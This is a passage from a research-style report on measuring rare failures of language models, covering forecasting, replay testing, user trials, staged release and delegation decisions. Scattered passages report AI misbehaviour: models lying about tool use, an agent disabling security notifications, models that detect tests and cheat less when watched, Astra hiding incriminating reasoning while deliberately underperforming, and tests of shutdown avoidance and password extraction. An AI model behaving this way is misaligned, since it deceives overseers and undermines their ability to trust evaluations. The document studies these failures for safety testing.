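4. Fit a straight line, ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*, where *S* is the share of queries that score at least *ψ*.
5. For a deployment of *n* queries, set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score, which gives *ψ* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. Then convert the score back to a probability.

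The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Under this theory, the largest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, the pattern for which the line is nearly straight at the top end.

Suppose the tenth-highest elicitation probability in the test is 0.1% (10⁻³), the highest is 1% (10⁻²), and the other eight lie on the line between them. The line implies that the exponent of the highest probability moves a third of the way to zero each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

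| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 26% | Forecast |

A company that saw no failures in its test could learn that 100,000 queries would probably include one that produces a failure about one time in eight.

The worst query is not the only source of risk. Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one answer:

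aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If 10,000 queries each fail one time in 10,000, the aggregate risk is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual value. The longest extrapolation was 900-fold. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the versions of both before safety training.

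The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. With 1,000 test queries, the average error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the actual value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the ten-point method. Underestimates are more dangerous because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

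Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. Testers can calculate this directly from the model's word probabilities, which takes far less computation than drawing thousands of answers, but the result excludes answers that give the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 100 to 500 random answers to each query. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. This test is more realistic, but its longest extrapolation was only 100-fold.

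Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour that no user had asked for. They wrote about 100,000 sets of standing instructions for an assistant, then gave it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When none of the instructions in the test had made the assistant more likely than not to choose the bad option, their estimates were off by an average of 0.19 orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that a model's choice between two given options may be a poor guide to what it does in open-ended work.

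In all these experiments, the test queries and the later ones came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users start asking for different things, or when attackers change their queries after seeing the answers.

### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling makes rare failures common in the test, then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for this. Suppose 0.1% of the billing service's conversations involve a customer with two accounts, and the service fails in 20% of these and no others. Its overall failure rate is then 0.02%. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about one such conversation and would have an 82% chance of containing no failures.

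The company could instead test 500 conversations of each kind. It would then weight each conversation by its kind's share of use divided by that kind's share of the test.

| Kind of customer | Share of use | Share of test | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 100 | 0.2 |
| One account | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 0.2/1,000, or 0.02%, which is correct. A random sample would need about 625,000 conversations to be as precise.

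However, the weights have to be right. If the company has merged with a rival and customers with two accounts now make up 1% of use, the true failure rate is 0.2%, ten times the estimate, but the test results would be the same.

The other danger is that cases the tester thought were safe sometimes fail. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations with customers who have one account also fails. The true rate is then about 0.12%, but there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 ordinary conversations fails and the estimate stays near 0.02%. If one does fail, it adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimate. Even if none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate for these customers is still as high as 0.6%.

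Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) note in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that the altered sample has to cover every region where failures occur, and that designing it usually requires the knowledge it is supposed to provide. Testing on the altered sample also causes many failures, which may be unacceptable if each one does real damage.

### Drawing answers from a less safe copy

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the answers a model might give to a single query. This removes the problem of guessing the weights, because anyone with full access to a language model can calculate the probability of any answer. They make an altered copy that gives harmful answers more often, draw *k* answers from the copy, and have a judge mark each one:

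estimated failure probability = (1/*k*) × Σ [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *x*, *q*(*x*) is the probability that the copy gives it, and *h*(*x*) is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 if not. If the original gives a certain harmful answer once in a million tries and the copy gives it once in 100, each time the copy gives that answer, it counts as 0.0001 of a failure.

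The copy must be able to give every harmful answer that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by blending some of the original model into the copy, but a possible answer may still not appear among 500 draws. The alteration must also be mild enough that the copy still writes like the original. Otherwise a few answers with very large weights largely determine the result. Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the queries to choose the strength of the alteration.

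Most of the method's estimates from 1,000 weighted answers agreed well with estimates from 10,000 direct answers to each query. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling for the same accuracy, and could estimate a failure probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts, though on only 20 questions for each.

The check is weak for the rarest failures. A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear only about once in the direct sample, and the comparison excluded queries for which direct sampling found no failures. Angell and colleagues also report much lower estimates, including one of five in a trillion. That failure may be extremely rare, or the copy may seldom have given the kind of harmful answer the original would give.

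An accurate failure estimate for one query may be a poor guide to another, even a rewording of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the system. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's failure probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording, a difference that repeating the original wording would not have revealed.

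To predict the risk from unseen queries, researchers used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the highest failure probability in the other 70%. The forecasts were close. But the researchers split the requests at random, so nearly every request in the second group would have had other wordings in the first. The second group was also little more than twice as large as the first. The result supports forecasts about new wordings of familiar requests, which are much easier than forecasts about new kinds of request.

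A customer who rents a model over the internet usually can't use this method, because it requires access to the model's internal numbers. Angell and colleagues also tested it only on single questions, and only on models that do not reason at length before answering.

### Reaching rarer outputs without an altered copy

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from physics for studying events too rare to wait for. A program takes a finished text, cuts it at some point and has the model write a new ending. It then keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours the rare property. The program repeats this many times, varying how strongly the rule favours that property, and reweights the combined results.

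The method also produces many examples of the rare output, so developers can study what those examples have in common. Dorman and colleagues used it to estimate how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. With 8 million generated texts, they could study outputs with an estimated frequency of one in 100 trillion, according to the paper's lay summary. No one can check such a figure by direct sampling. A formula scored readability, so the experiment avoided the problem of a judge that makes mistakes more often than the model does.

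*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also uses only samples from the original model. Its method periodically shifts computation to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in the failure. On safety tasks, the paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling, with both small and large models. The method should help least when a harmful answer looks harmless until its last sentence.

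### When the test misses a whole kind of failure

Schwarzer and Niekum found that the ten-point forecast usually predicts too much risk, even when the line really is straight, because of random scatter in the ten highest values. For a 100-fold extrapolation, the average overshoot is equivalent to forecasting for a deployment about 4.6 times larger than the real one. This fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with about half the time for an unbiased method.

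The dangerous exception is a rare kind of query with a high failure rate, which Schwarzer and Niekum call a rare mode. If it makes up a share *ε* of use, the chance that *m* test queries miss it and *N* later queries include it is

(1 − *ε*)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − *ε*)ᴺ]

Suppose one query in 20,000 is in a language that the safety training left out, and these queries fail 90% of the time. With 1,000 test queries and 100,000 in use, the chance that none appears in the test but at least one appears in use is 0.951 × 0.993, or about 94%. In that case, the ten highest values in the test would all come from ordinary queries, and the forecast for the worst query would still be 13%, as in the table above, instead of 90%. The company could use a Good–Turing estimate to gauge how much of its use falls in unseen types, but not how often queries of those types fail.

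The zero-failure bound, 0.3% for 1,000 clean queries, still covers the unseen language, which adds only 0.0045 percentage points to the failure rate. The forecast is more specific than the bound because it assumes that the worst unseen queries continue the pattern of the worst ones in the test. A mode that the test missed breaks that assumption, and the test results would not reveal it.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on real chatbot conversations, using measures such as reply length and a toxicity score. When they used 5,000 conversations to forecast results for 50,000, the forecasts ranged from too low on average for one measure to far too high for another. Testers therefore can't correct the forecasts by subtracting a standard amount.

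Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model to make its failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a pool of tasks into a small test set and a larger mock deployment, forecast the worst result in the deployment, and trained the model to reduce the forecast error. At first, this often made models more predictable by making them fail more, so Schwarzer and Niekum blocked changes that would increase the risk on any task.

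They tested the remedy on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The model had to keep a one-word password secret, and about 0.3% of the prompts were attacks a program had optimised to extract it. The training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. Training the model directly not to leak the password made it equally safe but reduced that error less than 20-fold.

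In a second experiment, a program had to cross an eight-by-eight grid without hitting traps. The remedy reduced the error 14-fold, no better than direct training, which reduced it 15-fold. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, the reduction was only about 1.4-fold over three runs, partly because the forecasts were better to begin with.

These experiments don't solve the problem of an unknown failure mode. The passwords in the final test were new, but the model had already trained on the same kind of attack. Developers therefore need examples of the rare failure to use the remedy, and they can also add those examples to the test.

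### Why red-teaming does not give a failure rate

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a system fail, either by hand or with a program that writes and improves its own attacks. It is a form of debug testing, so the share of attempts that succeed depends on which attacks the team chose and is not an estimate of the failure rate in use.

Jones and colleagues point out that a search for failures can find some so rare that they would never occur in use, and can miss more common ones by looking in the wrong place. To estimate a failure rate from the search results, testers would need to know how often users will send similar queries. Attackers can change that frequency overnight, because one person can publish a prompt that works and thousands can copy it.

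Elicitation probabilities are more useful for assessing attackers, because they indicate how much effort an attack takes. A prompt that succeeds one time in 10,000 looks safe in a short test, but someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Red-teaming can also identify which situations to test, which the statistical methods cannot do. In the billing example, someone had to discover that the service mishandles customers with two accounts before the company could test more of them. Once a red team has found such a weakness, testers can measure how often it causes a failure and use logs to estimate how often the situation arises. If a skilled team finds nothing, that is somewhat reassuring, but no formula can turn it into an upper bound on the failure rate.

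### Which extrapolations the evidence supports

| Extrapolation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| One query to one model, down to about one failure in 10,000 answers | Good, because direct sampling gives similar results |
| The worst of up to about 1,000 times as many queries from the same source | Moderate, with most forecasts within a factor of ten and some far out |
| From thousands of queries to billions | No direct check |
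| New kinds of request, or attackers who adapt | No direct check |

Jones and colleagues expect their method to work for much larger deployments, since a billion queries is only a little further along a logarithmic scale. But each tenfold increase in deployment size leaves more room for kinds of query that the test missed. If the test has 10,000 queries and the deployment has a billion, any kind that makes up between about one in a billion and one in 10,000 of the queries in use could easily appear in the deployment but not in the test.

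The company with 10,000 clean answers can therefore claim a failure probability below 0.03%, but it can't use a forecast to claim one in a billion. A high forecast is still a good reason to delay release and examine the worst queries, even though it may be a false alarm. The company would also get a low forecast if its test had missed the most dangerous queries, so a low forecast is only a weak reason to go ahead.

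## Testing generative models in live use

The forecasts in the last section depend on later queries coming from the same source as the test queries. The simplest way to make that true is to take the test cases from real use. A developer or customer can replay past conversations with a new model, run the model silently alongside the people who do the work, try it with real users, or release it to a small share of users first. Each successive method requires fewer assumptions about future use, but the model's mistakes can hurt more people.

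### Replaying past conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI replays ChatGPT conversations before releasing a model. OpenAI picks random messages from recent conversations, with identifying details removed, and deletes everything after each one. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. A judge model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each kind is the forecast for the new model. After the release, the same judge checks real conversations.

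For GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, the researchers fixed their final forecasts before they looked at the outcomes. But they had improved the replay software after the release, so the forecasts were not strictly made in advance. The table gives five of the 20, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
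| Lying about its use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Over three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, got seven right.

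Assuming that every rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2 took much less work than replay and did about as well overall for GPT-5.4. Replay came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It did have an advantage for larger changes, which a developer most needs to know about before a release. Of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, replay came closer for eight.

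The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. It was 21 times too low, so assuming no change would have been more accurate. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. They estimate that without those differences, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed what they think was the main cause, but only forecasts for later models can show whether the fix was enough.

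A close match between forecast and outcome also doesn't show that either figure is the true failure rate. Both figures come from the same judge model, so they both leave out any failure it fails to detect.

Replay covers only the kinds of conversation in the sample. This sample left out business customers, OpenAI's programming tool Codex and conversations with attached files. Like any sample of practical size, it can also miss very rare failures. Because each conversation stops at the new reply, replay can't show what the user would have done next.

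A hospital that logs its staff's requests could use the method on its own cases. Outsiders can use public conversations instead, though with less accuracy. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations.

OpenAI now includes such results in its system cards, the reports on testing that developers publish with a new model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published the card on release day, so it could not yet compare that result with what happened when customers used Astra.

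### Silent running beside people

A clinic can run a language model silently, as the Toronto hospital did with its kidney model. The language model would draft a letter after every visit while the doctor wrote the real one, and specialists would check the drafts against the patients' records.

A silent trial can reveal faults that replaying archived records hides, because the model gets each record as it stood on the day. An archived record may already contain the doctor's letter or the following week's test results, and a model that can read them will look better than it is. Epic's sepsis scores benefited from hindsight in a similar way. A silent trial also shows whether the draft is ready when the doctor needs it.

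The method works less well for conversations. If a patient writes to a receptionist, the patient's next message answers the receptionist and not the silent model, so the test can't show how a conversation with the model would have gone.

Even for letters, the doctors' reactions remain untested. A hurried doctor may sign a letter that names the wrong drug, and a cautious one may rewrite good letters and save no time. Doctors may also write shorter notes once they know a model will expand them. The release itself would then change the operational profile, and no test on earlier notes could include that change.

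### Why users have to be in the test

A randomised trial with 1,298 members of the British public shows how far a model's own score can be from the results people get when they use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave each participant one or two of ten written medical scenarios. They asked participants to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search.

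| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models advising a simulated patient | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Models advising real people | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the people with a language model. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action.

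Part of the loss came from users giving the models incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the user added more symptoms later. Doctors fill such gaps by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

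People also failed to use good advice. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as people named one in their final answers. On average, a model suggested 2.2 conditions, only about a third of them right, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

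None of the tests without real users predicted these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a scenario's conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people who used it for that scenario succeeded. The simulated patients, played by another language model, were too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real people.

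Bean and colleagues published the trial in February 2026 but collected the data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models may ask better questions, so the exact percentages should not be applied to them. However, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (August 2026) still relies on this trial for evidence about patients, and its own tests used models alone. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites another recent study, which used written cases without users. In that study, ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Even with better models, a test without users would not be a safe substitute for a test with them, because the two measure different things.

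The trial was still not a test in live use, because the participants were acting out a scenario, felt no pain or fear, and had no real decision to make.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to a small share of ordinary users and extends it to more only if the results are good enough. Unlike a trial with volunteers, a staged release includes real problems, real consequences and whatever unexpected uses people find.

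Suppose the billing service handles 100,000 conversations a week and has a serious failure in 1% of them. The company sends a random 2% of conversations to a new version for a week and checks all 2,000. It decides in advance to return to the old version if more than 30 fail. A new version as good as the old one would have about a 1% chance of being rolled back, and one that fails twice as often would have a 94% chance. The worse version would cause about 20 extra serious failures during the week, compared with 1,000 if every customer had received it.

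Choosing at random gives the two versions the same mix of disputes. If the company gave the new version only to volunteers or employees, a difference between the groups of users could be mistaken for a difference between the versions.

The rule is much weaker against rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has an 82% chance of not appearing in the 2,000. Some harms also take longer than a week to appear, and a rollback does not undo them. OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. The forum post *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues that the model kept encouraging delusions in some users after the rollback, though the post is a polemic and offers no measurements.

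OpenAI uses its own staff for an early stage of live testing. Astra had to pass tests of its behaviour before any internal use, and the company still restricted it at first. Monitoring software covered every internal task in which Astra used tools, and could alert people able to stop the work. OpenAI added similar monitoring to the public release.

Internal use can turn up failures that test designers would not think of. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that a user at OpenAI told an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, not to send messages on the office messaging service Slack. The agent took this to include security notifications and turned them off. OpenAI also paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after incidents with it, and turned the failures into new tests. The company says that better results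 on those tests led to safer behaviour in live use. This result is useful evidence about known failures, but employees at an AI company will not use a model in all the ways that hospitals or banks do.

### Models that can tell they are being tested

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If this recognition changes its behaviour, a run of successes is evidence only of how the model behaves in situations that look like tests. Running more tests does not help, because they all differ from real use in the same way.

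Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported with OpenAI in September 2025 that evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Some models have since come to recognise tests easily. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label records of its own work as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each standard test as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. It often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers also found this ability in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

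Recognising a test does no harm if the model then behaves as usual, so testers need to know whether its choices change. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a late-2026 model, reports that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the records from its automated behaviour audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. A judge model produced these percentages using evidence about the network's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the card for giving little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

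A small experiment on the related model Fable 5.2 suggests that a model can look safer when it is aware that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on a programming task that tempts a model to cheat, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. A tester who saw only the lower rate would underestimate the higher one almost fivefold. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% without the line and 53% with it. The experiment covers only one task, and the author calls the work tentative.

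Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae describes an OpenAI study of whether six models respected warnings while they worked. All six did so 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test than in similar real tasks. The models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% in real use. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could only roughly match test tasks to real ones.

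Because the error can be in either direction, testers can't correct for it by a fixed amount. They can compare results with and without a line announcing a test, as in the Fable experiment. If the two rates differ, the test result is a poor guide to how the model behaves in use, though equal rates would not rule out that the model is reacting to subtler cues.

Another response is to make tests resemble real use. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. This is strong evidence that replay removes the obvious signs of a test, at least in ordinary chat. However, the comparison somewhat favours replay, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations that an identical model had begun. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits as complementary ways to measure behaviour. Infobae also reports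 OpenAI's warning that a test that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so developers have to keep updating their tests.

Reading a model's written reasoning, which developers often do to detect whether it has recognised a test, may become less dependable. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could also escape detection when testers told it to underperform deliberately and hide that it was doing so. OpenAI has not shown that Astra does this unprompted, but a lack of incriminating reasoning is now weaker evidence that a model did not recognise the test.

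### When the test itself can do harm

A bad clinic letter does no damage if nobody sends it, but an agent that can send emails, change files or make payments may do damage during the test. Williams and colleagues point out that giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harms the test is meant to predict.

They therefore used a second language model to imitate the tools. When the agent asked for a file or ran a command, the second model supplied a plausible result. It could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past responses from the same tools, and live services that it could read but not change. A judge model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. The judge mistook simulated runs for real ones 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, about the rate expected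 from guessing. The researchers chose only tasks for which they had the complete code, so other kinds of work may be harder to imitate.

A simulation run by a second model leaves out whatever that model doesn't know about the real system, so testers have a reason to use live access. They then depend on barriers to keep the test contained. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that some evaluations its staff had misconfigured had reached three real organisations. Testers should therefore check the barriers separately before they start, because a model's good behaviour so far doesn't show that the barriers work.

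The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran 122 tests with live internet access and found unsanctioned actions in ten of them (8.2%). The counterpart of the zero-failure arithmetic would give an upper bound of just under 14%. Neither figure is a failure rate for a product in use, because the runs were not a random sample of customers' requests, a customer's version may have other tools, permissions and safeguards, and one long test run is not equivalent to one short conversation. The result does show that such actions can happen with live access, and that they were common enough in those runs for anyone planning a similar test to prepare for them.

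### When the evidence lapses

A change to the model, its standing instructions or its tools can invalidate a reliability claim, and Zhao notes that a change in the surrounding environment can too. Such changes can happen within weeks. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and by 29 September had added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Results from separate conversations provide little evidence about how reliable an always-on agent is, even though the model is the same.

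The rate of lying about tools more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, so a customer who relied on the old record would have badly underestimated the new rate. But nine of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5. An old record can therefore be a reasonable starting guess for a new version, as in the Bayesian calculation for the billing service, but only a new test can show which rates have changed.

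Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next, so keeping one version is at most a partial solution. Changes in what users asked may explain some of this variation, but OpenAI was also adjusting its standing instructions during those periods, and the study can't separate the causes.

Establishing a 0.1% bound for the clinic letters took 250 hours of doctors' time. If the supplier updated the model every two months, repeating the full test each time would take 1,500 hours a year. The clinic could replay a stored set of requests after each update, and ask the supplier to keep the old version available during testing. A program can compare the drugs, doses and dates in the old and new drafts, and doctors can start with the letters where these differ. That would find many new errors quickly, but the clinic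 would still need a fresh random sample to claim the 0.1% bound again.

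## Deciding what to delegate on the evidence of tests

A clinic that has checked 3,000 letters without finding a failure still has to decide whether its doctors can stop reading new ones. Delegation means letting a system's output take effect with less human checking than before, or none. The decision depends on how much harm a failure would do as well as how likely it is. A clinic might accept a 0.1% chance of a wrong appointment time but not the same chance of a wrong drug.

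### When unchecked delegation pays

If all failures cost about the same, unchecked delegation pays when

upper bound on the failure probability × loss per failure < saving per task

If the billing service saves $5 of staff time per conversation and each serious failure costs $2,000, the upper bound on the failure rate must be below 5/2,000, or 0.25%. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 1,200 conversations without a failure. If each failure costs $1 million, the bound must be below 0.0005%, which takes about 600,000 conversations.

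Testing also costs money. If each check takes $3 of someone's time, 1,200 checks cost $3,600, and the company must delegate at least 720 conversations to earn that back. For 600,000 checks, the cost rises to $1.8 million and the number of conversations to 360,000. The supplier may have replaced the model by then.

The rule is deliberately cautious. If the company treats every failure probability as equally plausible before the test, its average estimate after *n* clean conversations is 1/(*n* + 2), about a third of the upper bound. A company that cared only about its average result over many such decisions could therefore delegate after about 400 clean conversations. The other 800 that the rule requires reduce the risk of delegating to a bad system that passed by luck.

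When failures differ in severity, the company has to add up the expected loss from each kind. Suppose 2% of conversations contain a mistake that costs $10, and 0.001% lead to a lawsuit that costs $1 million. The small mistakes cost an average of 20 cents per conversation and the lawsuits cost $10, which is twice the saving. A test of 1,200 conversations would measure the small mistakes well but almost certainly include no conversation that leads to a lawsuit.

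The rule fails when a loss is irreversible. A company can offset many $2,000 losses with later savings, but not a loss that puts it out of business, and no saving makes up for a patient's death. The person who saves the money may also not be the person harmed.

It also breaks down when failures happen together. A service with a failure probability of 0.2% would have about 200 serious failures in 100,000 conversations. Staff can fix them if they are spread over a year, but if one faulty update causes all 200 in an afternoon, each may cost far more than $2,000 because nobody is free to deal with it in time.

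### Giving the system less to get wrong

If the bound is weak, the clinic could test more, or it could narrow the outputs so that the model picks one of four instructions for the family doctor: "review in a year", "review in six weeks", "refer for surgery" or "ask the specialist". Testers can then compare each choice with a doctor's, as they would for a classifier. The last option gives the model a safe choice when none of the others fits. The clinic loses the explanation a full letter would have contained, and it still has to sample real requests, because limiting the outputs does not simplify the inputs.

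Limiting a system's permissions reduces the loss per failure, not the probability of failure. If the company lowers the billing service's refund limit from $2,000 to $50, the acceptable failure probability rises from 0.25% to 10%. About 30 conversations without a failure would then be enough, provided a wrong refund is the worst thing the service can do. The company would also need a daily limit on total refunds, since the service could pay $50 many times.

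Making actions reversible works in a similar way. Suppose the company holds each $2,000 payment for a day, and staff catch 90% of the wrong ones in that time at a cost of $10 each. The average loss per failure falls to $209, so the service needs about 125 clean conversations instead of 1,200.

A separate program, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a guard, can enforce such limits. Their example is automatic emergency braking, which uses a simple sensor, such as radar, and a model of how a vehicle moves. This simplicity lets engineers give strong assurance that it works in a narrow range of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour. The guard limits the damage even if nobody can explain how the car's main driving system works.

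Guards also cause false alarms. A car that brakes hard for a cardboard box may be hit from behind. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting a second learned system between the main one and the guard, which might change lanes early when it detects a possible hazard ahead. This system would only have to make emergency braking rarer, not guarantee safety. For the billing service, a guard that wrongly stopped 3% of good conversations, at $20 of staff time each, would use up 60 cents of the $5 saving.

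### Letting the system decline

A system can also pass hard cases to a person, but it needs a way to identify them, and its own stated confidence may be useless for this. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited the small language model that Apple lets developers build into apps for its devices. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged about 99% and was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

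Asking the same question several times worked better, because guesses tend to vary. Agreement among five answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on school mathematics. Pandey and colleagues then had the system withhold its answer whenever the repeated answers disagreed. Confident answers to questions with a false premise, such as one about something that does not exist, fell from 75% to 3%. Accuracy among the answers it gave rose from 43% to 83%.

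The check achieves this by withholding many answers. Without it, 43 of every 100 answers were right. If the check only withholds answers and never corrects them, at most those 43 right answers remain. Since 83% of the remaining answers are right, the system can have given at most 52 answers and must have withheld at least 48. The remaining 17% error rate is still high. If each answer saves $5, delegation would pay only if an error cost less than about $29. A model that repeats the same wrong answer also passes the check, and larger models may benefit more or less than this one did.

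Conformal calibration puts a number on how often such a method will succeed. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, applies it to systems that a customer can only query from outside. The method has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of *n* questions from future use and ask the system each one several times, for example ten.
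2. Group the answers that mean the same, and rank the groups by size.
3. Give each question a score, which is the rank of the first acceptable group. The score is 1 if the most common answer is right.
4. Use the *n* scores to decide how many groups to keep for later questions.

The last step works because the score of a new question from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of scores. Suppose that, of 100 sampled questions, the top answer is right for 93 and the second for another four. To include an acceptable answer at least 95% of the time, the method takes the 96th lowest of the 100 scores (0.95 × 101, rounded up). That score is 2, so the method keeps the top two groups. The system could act on the answer when all ten answers agree, since there is then only one group, and ask a person when two groups remain.

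Mouzouni also defines a reliability level as the number of questions whose top answer was right, divided by *n* + 1. In the example it is 93/101, or 92.1%. Calculating it takes only 50 to 100 human judgements, which are quick because the person just marks each top answer right or wrong. The level was 94.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on school mathematics and 66.5% for the smaller GPT-4.1-nano on a broad set of exam questions.

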